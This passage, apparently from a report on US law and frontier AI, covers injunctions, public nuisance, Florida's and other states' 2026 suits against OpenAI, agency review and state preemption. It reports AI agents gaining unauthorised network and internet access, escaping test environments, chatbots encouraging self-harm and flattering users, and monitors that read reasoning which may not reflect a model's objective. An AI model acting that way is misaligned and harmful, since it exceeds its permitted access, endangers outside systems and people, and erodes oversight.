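Even a week's wait for a court order can be too long if the developer is testing another agent. The Ohio hospital can wait two years for its $5 million, because the payment, with interest, would still cover the servers, but a patient who dies in a diverted ambulance has no comparable remedy. Damages help with irreversible harm only if the threat of them changes what the developer does beforehand.

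An injunction can stop the tests before anyone else is hurt. If the developer disobeys, a judge can hold it in contempt, impose fines that grow daily and, as a last resort, jail the people responsible. A developer facing only damages can decide that a risk is worth taking even if it has to pay them, but an injunction takes that choice away. Judges are therefore cautious about granting one, especially before a trial, when neither side has proved anything.

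### The test for an early order

The usual federal test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over whether the Navy's sonar exercises off California harmed whales. A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show four things:

- It is likely to win the case.
- It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardships favours it.
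- The order is in the public interest.

A plaintiff with standing who wants to stop a frontier developer's training run has to show that they will probably win, so they need to identify a law that the run breaks. No federal statute prohibits training a powerful model. A computer-crime or nuisance claim fits an agent that breaks into other people's networks much better than it fits the training itself.

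A plaintiff whose main fear is extinction would struggle to prove irreparable harm. In *Winter* the Supreme Court held that such harm must be likely, rejecting a lower court's view that a "possibility" was enough. A 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe is alarming but doesn't meet that standard. The plaintiff would have a stronger argument that the developer's agents will probably break into another network, since they have done so before. But a judge who accepted this argument would probably order better containment rather than a halt to development, because an injunction should go no further than is needed to prevent the harm that justifies it.

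A pause doesn't destroy the developer's work, because it can save a partly trained model and continue later. The hardship is that expensive chips sit idle and the developer may lose its lead over rivals, which nobody can restore. A private plaintiff normally has to post security to cover the defendant's losses in case the order turns out to be wrong. Judges sometimes ask public-interest groups for only a token sum, but a nonprofit that had to guarantee even a tenth of a large developer's losses would have to give up.

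There are public-interest reasons both for and against an order to pause development, since a pause could delay dangers but also new medicines. In *Winter* the Court gave great weight to senior officers' view that the Navy needed realistic training. A developer with a defence contract might similarly get a senior officer to say that the military needs its next model.

In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner put the main trade-off into a formula. Let *P* be the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, *Hₚ* the harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and *H_d* the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The judge should grant the order if:

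*P* × *Hₚ* > (1 − *P*) × *H_d*

Suppose the plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning and a pause until trial would cost the developer $500 million. The run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster before the trial, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Under the formula, that harm times the plaintiff's 40% chance of winning is $400 million, and the developer's cost times the 60% chance that the plaintiff loses is $300 million, so the judge should stop the run. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 2,000, the first figure would fall to $200 million and the run should continue. Under *Winter* the plaintiff would lose in both cases, because the disaster is unlikely, however large it would be. The formula handles rare catastrophes more sensibly than *Winter* does, but like Weil's punitive damages it depends on a contested probability.

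In 1979 the US government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Judge Robert Warren granted the order, although the catastrophe he feared might never happen, because wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear annihilation. The government had two advantages that an opponent of AI training would lack: a statute that expressly authorised such orders, and its own officials' evidence about the weapon. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

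### When the plaintiff is a government

Officials often face an easier test for injunctions in state courts. In California, if a public body sues under a law that provides for injunctions and is likely to win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm. Florida courts have gone further. In *Ware v. Polk County* (2005), an appeal court presumed irreparable harm when a county sued to enforce its own rules. Federal agencies get less help. The Supreme Court held in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) that the National Labor Relations Board must normally meet the same four-part test as anyone else.

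California used its presumption against Uber and Lyft in 2020. The state sued in May to make the companies treat their drivers as employees, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction in August. The companies obtained a delay while they appealed. They lost the appeal in October, but the order never took effect because voters approved a measure in November that exempted them. The companies had spent heavily to promote the measure.

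### Public nuisance

Most of these official suits need a legal basis broader than a single statute, and public nuisance is the usual choice. It covers unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as the use of a road or clean water. The traditional remedy is abatement, which means ending the nuisance or paying to clean it up. A court can act before any injury occurs. American judges in the nineteenth century treated gunpowder stored near houses as a nuisance even when it had not exploded, which is a promising precedent for suits that could be brought over badly contained AI agents.

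States and cities brought public nuisance claims against companies that made or sold opioid painkillers. A judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay Oklahoma $465 million in 2019, but the state's supreme court reversed the order in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. In 2024 Ohio's supreme court held that a state statute barred similar claims, removing the basis for a $650 million award against three pharmacy chains. The threat of nuisance suits still achieved more than the judgments did. Companies in the opioid litigation have agreed to pay more than $50 billion, mostly in settlements, and three large distributors had to set up an independent clearinghouse that tracks where the drugs go.

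Climate plaintiffs have had less success. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states asked a court to cap power companies' emissions. The Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had displaced their claim under federal common law, and added that federal judges "lack the scientific, economic, and technological resources" of an agency. Cities and counties then sued oil companies under state law, mostly for money. Courts in Hawaii and Colorado let such suits go ahead, while judges in several other states dismissed them. Cases that local governments in California filed in 2017 had not reached trial eight years later.

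AI fits the older idea of nuisance better than opioids do in one respect. A drugmaker loses control of a pill once it sells it, but a developer runs its agents on computers it controls or rents and can usually switch them off. An escaped agent that attacks strangers is more like a leaking reservoir than a misleading advertisement. Complaints about what a chatbot tells its own users are closer to the Oklahoma case, and may fail for the same reason.

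### Florida against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict product liability and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while the chatbot encouraged self-harm and violence, and that Altman personally pushed through the release of GPT-4o without enough safety review. The state wants damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and permanent orders on how OpenAI collects children's data and describes the risks. If a court found one wilful violation for each of 20,000 children, the penalties would total at most $200 million, a small sum for a company Florida values at over $850 billion.

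Deciding which court should hear the case then took more than three months. OpenAI moved it to federal court because the complaint refers to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law. Florida had written that it was bringing no federal claims, and on 10 July it asked Judge Aileen Cannon to send the case back, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The federal court sent it back in September, holding that it had no jurisdiction, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports.

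On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state also asked the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and to stop ChatGPT from using first-person language and prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. As evidence of danger, the state cited the Hugging Face attack, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. It also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) adds that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

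The request to stop new models has a weakness that the requests about children don't. Florida's complaint, filed before the Hugging Face attack, is about a chatbot that Floridians use. It doesn't ask the court to halt development. An early injunction is supposed to preserve the court's ability to grant what the plaintiff wants at the end of the case, and in *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945) the Supreme Court overturned one that dealt with a matter outside the suit. That ruling doesn't bind Florida state courts, and the state could amend its complaint to cover the agents. Until it does, OpenAI has a good argument that the requested order doesn't match the claims.

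Florida also argued that this was a rare injunction because OpenAI had "publicly endorsed it", citing the company's calls for government limits. However, Altman had supported a slowdown by the whole industry, and OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI had already announced that it was pausing the training of its most capable models when Florida filed the motion, so the motion can't have caused the pause. OpenAI said it would resume only with more safeguards and "alignment improvements". According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the cause was a security incident in September, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The June suit might have made OpenAI more cautious, but it didn't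 ask for a pause. The company had also stopped training for two weeks over the summer after the Hugging Face attack.

BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 23 October it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access. News reports up to early December mention no hearing or ruling on Florida's motion. OpenAI therefore chose when to begin and end the pause. It could now argue that the danger has passed, but American courts are wary of that argument when a defendant has stopped voluntarily and remains free to start again.

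### Eight more states

A coalition of state attorneys general had been investigating OpenAI since at least June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own courts. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia, and Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have shared with it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026).

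Orders on these claims would mostly govern advertising and the treatment of children. Iowa's separate count over the testing of autonomous agents is more likely to lead to an order that affects research. A court could limit how OpenAI tests agents without ruling on whether more capable models should exist, which is the question the nonprofits have put to the court in San Francisco.

A settlement is more likely than eight injunctions. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The agreement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and settled claims by nearly every state. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. A company that has to follow a rule gains if its rivals must follow it too, so a settlement with one AI developer could lead that developer to support regulation for all.

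### What the order would have to say

Because people can be punished for disobeying an injunction, a federal injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, and state courts have similar rules. An order that said "no new models without independent guardrails" would be hard to obey. The judge would have to decide whether a new model includes an old one with extra training, who counts as independent, and what a guardrail has to prevent. A careless definition could stop OpenAI from retraining a model to fix a dangerous flaw. A limit on computing power would be clearer, but developers can often make a model more capable without a larger training run.

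The government's first attempt to regulate Windows by injunction went badly. In December 1997 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to stop making computer manufacturers install its web browser along with Windows 95. Microsoft responded by offering them either an outdated version of Windows or one that wouldn't work, and said the order left it no alternative. An appeals court overturned the order six months later, partly because Jackson had not given Microsoft proper notice that he was considering it. A later case ended in a more practical settlement, under which three technical experts with access to Microsoft's source code checked whether the company was keeping its promises. Microsoft paid for their work, which continued until 2011.

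A court could supervise a training run in a similar way. The judge would set the conditions, and experts inside the company would report any breach. The company's own systems would have to handle emergencies, because no judge could respond to an escaping agent in time. OpenAI already has a suitable procedure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must stop the run. A court order could make this rule binding, so that managers couldn't waive it to meet a deadline.

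The monitoring might still fail because the tools depend partly on reading a model's written reasoning, which, as Fortune notes, doesn't always reflect the model's objective. A judge would need someone to test whether the monitoring detects problems, as well as to check that staff respond to its alerts.

### If one company stops

OpenAI can't train a model for everyone except Floridians, so an order against training would apply everywhere in practice, even though it came from a county of about 100,000 people. Courts in different places can also disagree. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that made Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, and a federal judge in California then ruled that nobody could enforce it in the United States. The next section covers whether a state may control research done elsewhere.

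An order against one developer would leave the others free to continue, which is one reason Tamlyn Hunt's suit in Hawaii failed. In the earlier example, five companies each contribute 0.2 percentage points to a 1% risk of catastrophe. Stopping one would reduce the total to 0.8% if the others didn't react. But if the other four rushed to win its customers, and the risk from each rose to 0.26 points, the total would be 1.04%, which is higher than it was before the order.

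The order makes more sense if the company it binds is unusually careless, and the evidence for that is mixed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, though they didn't technically escape, because someone had accidentally given them internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some work by August, but neither had stopped. In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, expected agreement to be difficult. One advantage of the nonprofits' suit over Florida's is that a judge who ordered all of the companies to pause would avoid the antitrust problem of a private deal, because they would be obeying a court.

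### Lawsuits and model releases

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, and had launched GPT-6 Astra by early September. The cases described so far have moved more slowly:

| Case | What happened in this time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Complaint to approval of the settlement | 23 months |
| *Musk v. Altman* | Federal complaint to verdict | 21 months |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Complaint to settlement | 15 months |
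| Anthropic's case in San Francisco against the defence department | Complaint to judgment | Under 6 months |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | Complaint to return to state court | Over 3 months |

In its complaint, Florida calls GPT-5.5 OpenAI's flagship, but that was out of date by the time the case returned to the court where it started. A ruling that GPT-4o flattered its users too much is of little use once OpenAI has withdrawn the model. Speed matters less if the order concerns how a company works. For example, a ruling on how to isolate a test environment could apply to the next ten models.

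Courts can be quick when the request is narrow. In the dispute over the alleged stalker, a judge kept one ChatGPT account suspended until a hearing the following month. In June 2025 Judge Trina Thompson temporarily stopped OpenAI from using the name "io" for its devices, within weeks of a trademark complaint from a company called IYO. But nine months later OpenAI was still trying to postpone the hearing on a longer order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Delay Trademark Suit After Abandoning ‘Io’ Name* (2026). A temporary order that lasts that long gives the plaintiff most of what it wants, whoever is right. Losing the use of a name for nine months does little damage, but a nine-month halt to training could ruin a developer that had done nothing wrong.

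Musk also asked for an early order to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused it in March 2025, about three months after he asked, and offered him an expedited trial instead. The trial began more than a year later, after the restructuring was complete.

### Filings written by AI

AI may be making the courts slower. The best-documented problem is invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York fined lawyers $5,000 for relying on cases that ChatGPT had made up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions that deal with such material had passed 500 entries by late 2025. Judges' staff make the same mistake. In October 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, told a senator that people in their offices had used AI to draft orders that the judges later withdrew.

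These incidents waste time because somebody has to look up each false case, but they occur in a small fraction of lawsuits and are a poor measure of total workload. A large increase in competent filings could be a larger problem. When a complaint that once cost $10,000 costs $20, people will bring claims they would have dropped. Many of those claims will be good ones, from tenants or patients who could never afford a lawyer, so a court that discouraged AI-written filings would shut out some people it ought to hear.

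A small increase in new cases can cause long delays in a busy court. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time a case spends in court is 1 ÷ (*c* − *a*), where *c* is the number of cases the court can finish in a year and *a* is the number that arrive. Suppose a court can finish 500 cases and receives 450. If arrivals rise by 9%, to 490, the gap shrinks from 50 to 10 and the average time becomes five times as long. The effect would be milder in practice because judges can take urgent cases first and dismiss hopeless ones quickly, but many judges can take on little more work. Federal civil cases that go to trial already take about three years to reach it.

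AI could also increase the number of cases a court can finish. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no live witnesses, with a human reviewing its decisions. Courts could more easily start by using AI to sort documents and check citations. A judge deciding whether to halt a developer's training would have reason not to rely on that developer's model, because the developer has a stake in the ruling.

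### Faster and better-informed courts

When Elon Musk tried to back out of buying Twitter in July 2022, the company sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery, a business court without juries. The judge scheduled a five-day trial for October. Musk completed the purchase that month, before the trial. The court could move that fast because its judges regularly handle company mergers, both sides had large legal teams, and the dispute was about one contract. A suit over a training run would raise questions that no court has answered, and the plaintiff might be a nonprofit with few lawyers.

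Europe's Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023, seats technically trained judges alongside legally trained ones on many of its panels. It aims to hold the final hearing at first instance within about a year. Judges on a similar court for AI would carry what they learned from one case to the next. But there may be too few suits over frontier training to keep such a court busy, as most of the suits against OpenAI concern chatbots or consumer protection. An industry that wants sympathetic judges could also influence a small specialist court more easily, since it would need to sway only a few appointments.

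Technical advisers are cheaper, and federal judges can already appoint them. The rules of evidence let a judge appoint an expert witness, though judges seldom do, and a judge may also appoint a "special master" to handle complicated matters. Suitable advisers are hard to find because most people who understand frontier training work for a developer, used to, or hope to. A court could ask for a list of candidates, with their financial interests disclosed, before an emergency arises, so that a judge doesn't spend the first fortnight deciding whom to appoint.

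Faster schedules are also risky, because a court that decides in ten days hasn't had time for discovery. As with early dismissals, a judge could reduce the risk by concentrating on one factual question. If the Ohio hospital asked for a halt, the question might be whether the developer's test environment can still reach the internet. The court's expert could inspect it in a few days. If the expert found that it could, the judge could forbid tests there until someone fixed the fault, and let the developer continue its other work.

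## How courts review regulators, and which government may regulate

A court order to fix a test environment binds only one developer. A regulator could require every developer to have safe test environments before any accident happens, but a developer can ask a court to strike down the requirement, and can also argue that the wrong government imposed it.

Suppose the US Department of Commerce issues a rule requiring a licence to train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Applicants must show that they can contain the model, and the penalty for training without a licence is $1 million a day. A developer whose application is denied sues the department in federal court.

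### Does a statute authorise the licence?

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. For 40 years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency.

The developer would also invoke the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had read its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" as permission to shift electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The Court ruled that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for a decision of such economic and political importance. An agency would probably need the same clear authority to stop any frontier training run.

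Older statutes are a weak basis for requiring a licence to train AI models. President Biden used the Defense Production Act to obtain developers' test results, but asking for results is a much smaller step than forbidding training. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that an emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not let him impose tariffs. A judge could be just as reluctant to hold that a general power over defence production lets the government require training licences.

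The government has come close to licensing a model without a new statute. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which meant withdrawing the model from the public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) calls this a de facto licensing regime, with a questionable legal basis and no due process for the company. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on procedure and judicial review, so Anthropic would have had fewer grounds to challenge the decision than the developer in the example. But export controls don't obviously cover a training run that no foreign national can access.

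A new statute would remove most of this risk if Congress wrote it precisely. Bullock criticises a June draft bill for letting auditors assess a developer's safety measures without specifying what happens if the measures are inadequate. The agency might try to fill that gap with its general power to make rules, but courts have become sceptical of reading such powers broadly. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has a similar gap. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets officials increase that threshold. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, a judge would be unlikely to read "increase" as permission to lower the threshold.

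### Did the agency give good reasons?

Before adopting most rules, an agency must publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. This often takes more than a year. The final rule can differ from the proposal, but not so much that people had no warning of the change. If the Commerce Department proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adopted 10²⁴, a small developer could object that it had seen no reason to comment on the proposal.

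A judge will also strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which mainly means that the agency ignored an important issue or failed to explain its choice. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices paused a plan to reduce smog that drifts across state lines because they thought the EPA had not properly answered a comment about what would happen if some states dropped out of the plan.

Commerce should therefore expect questions about its threshold. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient each year. After two years, a run of about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would produce a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁶ today, and the developer would not need a licence. The department could reply that operations are easy to count before training starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. It would also have to explain how it would keep the threshold up to date.

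The department would not have to prove that a catastrophe is likely. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the nuclear regulator had assumed that permanently stored waste would release no radiation. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption, reasoning that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". *Loper Bright* changed how courts read statutes but left this deference on scientific judgments largely intact. An agency with clear authority could thus act on a 1% risk of catastrophe, a risk that would probably be too low for a private plaintiff to get an injunction.

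### Who imposes the fine?

The Securities and Exchange Commission fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury because the case closely resembled an ordinary fraud lawsuit. A case against a developer for training an AI model without a licence would not resemble any long-established kind of lawsuit. It would be closer to *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Court let an agency impose penalties for breaches of new workplace safety duties, but the majority in *Jarkesy* read that decision narrowly.

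Commerce could avoid the dispute by asking a federal court to impose the fine. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Rep. Trahan's office, would take this route by having the US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in, sue to collect up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. Going to court is slower than having the agency impose the fine, and a jury may have to hear the evidence. Refusing or revoking a licence doesn't raise the same problem because the developer loses a permission and pays no penalty, so the department could probably decide that itself after a fair hearing.

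### Speech and property

xAI has argued that an AI model is a form of expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). If so, a training licence might restrict speech before anyone has spoken, which American courts rarely allow.

Courts have accepted part of this argument for ordinary software. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician challenged a rule that required a licence to publish encryption code online. A panel of appeal judges struck the rule down, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion over who got a licence. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rule. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed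 at what the program did. A licensing rule that depends on containment is also aimed at what a model can do. The rule would be much harder to defend if officials could refuse a licence because they disliked a model's political answers. Publishing open weights is closer to Bernstein's situation than training a model privately, so a rule against publication carries more legal risk than a rule on training.

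Disclosure rules can also violate the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define hate speech and extremism. Courts are more likely to uphold requirements to state neutral facts about a product. A developer would therefore have a stronger case against having to publish its opinion on whether a model could cause a catastrophe than against having to report how many operations it used to train the model.

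The developer might also claim that the government had taken its property and owed it compensation. Refusing a licence would rarely support such a claim, because the developer could still use its chips for smaller models or rent them out. Trade secrets are a more serious concern. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company could be owed compensation if the EPA disclosed pesticide data it had promised to keep confidential, but not if the company had submitted the data without such a promise. Commerce should therefore state in advance what it will publish. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark, 2025) examines First Amendment, administrative-law and Fourteenth Amendment challenges, and concludes that effective AI regulation is possible if lawmakers prepare for these challenges.

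### Who can challenge a rule, and who can challenge its absence

The developer can easily show standing, because it can't train its model. In *Lujan*, the Supreme Court said there is ordinarily "little question" that a regulated party has an injury. If the plaintiff complains that the government has not regulated someone else, "much more is needed", because the injury depends on how that other party would respond to regulation. The teacher in Oregon would have to show that Commerce should have required a licence, and also that the licence would have changed what developers did and made the teacher safer.

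*Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025) extended the advantage to businesses that a rule does not regulate directly. Fuel companies challenged the EPA's approval of California rules that made carmakers sell more electric vehicles. The Court held, seven to two, that the companies had standing because drivers of electric cars buy less petrol. They did not need evidence from carmakers to prove that fuel sales would recover without the rules. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented and warned of a perception that "moneyed interests enjoy an easier road to relief". A company that makes AI chips could use the same reasoning to challenge the licence, because fewer training runs would mean fewer sales.

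Other doctrines also make it easier to challenge a rule than to challenge an agency's failure to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), it held that judges can compel an agency to act only if the law requires a specific action. Companies also have more time to sue. In *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024), a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 rule on card fees, and the Court held that the six-year deadline began when the rule injured the truck stop. An AI developer founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a licensing rule from 2027.

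People who want a new rule can petition the agency for one and ask a court to review a refusal. In 1999, environmental groups asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. They won in the Supreme Court in 2007, by five votes to four, and only because Massachusetts, which was losing coastline, had joined the case. The Court ordered the agency to reconsider but did not order it to regulate.

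If companies can challenge rules that are too strict but nobody can challenge rules that are too weak, rules can become weaker over time even if judges decide every case fairly. Suppose an agency writes ten rules, five too strict and five too weak. Companies challenge the five strict ones and the courts correct three, leaving two rules that are too strict and five that are too weak. An agency that wants to avoid lawsuits also has a reason to make its next rule too weak.

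There is a good defence of letting regulated companies sue an agency when people who want more regulation cannot. A regulated company faces fines or prison if it disobeys, so it needs a way to find out whether the command is lawful. Officials sometimes abuse their power, as a judge in San Francisco found in Anthropic's case against the defence department. People who want more regulation can vote or lobby for it. If they could sue for it instead, a court could order an agency to write AI rules, and the agency might then stop inspecting something more dangerous.

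This defence justifies giving companies access to the courts, but it is a weaker reason to refuse access to others, especially when Congress has already set the priority. For example, the FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write certain rules. A court that enforced the deadline would be carrying out Congress's choice, although the plaintiff would still need an injury, which insurers might have. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), car insurers challenged the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts. They won because officials had not considered requiring airbags alone. An insurer that pays for AI accidents would have a similar financial stake in strong rules.

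### Federal law and state law

Federal law overrides state law in three main ways. Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. Federal law also overrides a state law if a company can't obey both, or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. Finally, federal regulation can be so thorough that it leaves no room for state regulation, as with nuclear safety. Even in that field, the Supreme Court held in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) that federal law did not stop a jury from awarding $10 million in punitive damages after a worker was contaminated with plutonium. A federal training licence would therefore not necessarily prevent the Ohio hospital from suing under state law.

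States face another limit even when Congress has not legislated. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden that trade too heavily. This rule is less strict than AI companies would like. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in tiny pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The Court refused to strike down a law merely because it changed how businesses operated in other states.

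Ohio could probably require developers that sell AI services in the state to contain their agents. An Ohio law that banned large training runs in California, whether or not the developer did business in Ohio, would be much harder to defend in court. Florida's request to stop OpenAI from developing new models is between the two. OpenAI has many users in Florida, but much of what the state wants to stop takes place elsewhere and may never reach them. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court said Alabama could not punish a carmaker for conduct that was lawful in other states. Florida would do better to ask for conditions on the models OpenAI offers to Floridians, though conditions on release would not prevent an escape during training.

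### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump has tried to override state AI laws without a statute. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order of 11 December, he directed the attorney general to create a task force whose sole job is to challenge those laws. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and deny some federal broadband money to states that had them. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to preempt state laws under their existing powers. He asked advisers to draft a preemption statute that would leave in place state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI.

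A president can't void a state law by executive order. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains that only the Constitution, statutes, treaties and regulations authorised by Congress can override state law. The order therefore relies on lawsuits and on withholding federal grants. It suggests arguing in court that state laws interfere with interstate commerce, but that argument looks weak after *Ross*. Withholding grants may be more effective, but Congress controls federal spending, and an agency needs authority from Congress to add conditions to a grant.

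The FTC's contribution has a similar weakness. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Courts would not have to accept the FTC's view. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld damages for a musician who lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. It gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's claim that its approval of the drug's label preempted such suits.

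### Colorado and Minnesota

xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block Colorado's AI Act, which would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The Justice Department joined the case later that month. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintended differences between racial groups or the sexes while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This appears to be the first time since the order that the federal government has tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

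Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure for a change, but industry had criticised the original law for two years and the legislature had already delayed it. EPIC objected that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's suit while the state prepared detailed rules for the replacement, which takes effect in January 2027.

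Minnesota has so far successfully defended its ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the ban restricted speech. The Justice Department supported the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's signing to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge said "without hesitation" that the balance favoured the state (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). xAI has appealed. The ruling shows that a company can lose a bid for an injunction by suing late, but it gives little guidance on AI and free speech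 because the judge did not discuss that question.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June states were "increasingly" regulating AI despite Trump's warning.

### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress could preempt state AI laws, which the order can't do. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans tried again that November. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Bullock points out that no existing preemption statute uses this phrase,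 so nobody can be sure how courts would interpret it.

The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers, but only on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one.

Two Ohio laws can illustrate how these proposals would apply. One requires developers to isolate their test environments, and the other requires them to report serious incidents within 24 hours, whereas the FRONTIER Act generally allows 72.

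| Proposal | Isolation of test environments | Reports within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years |
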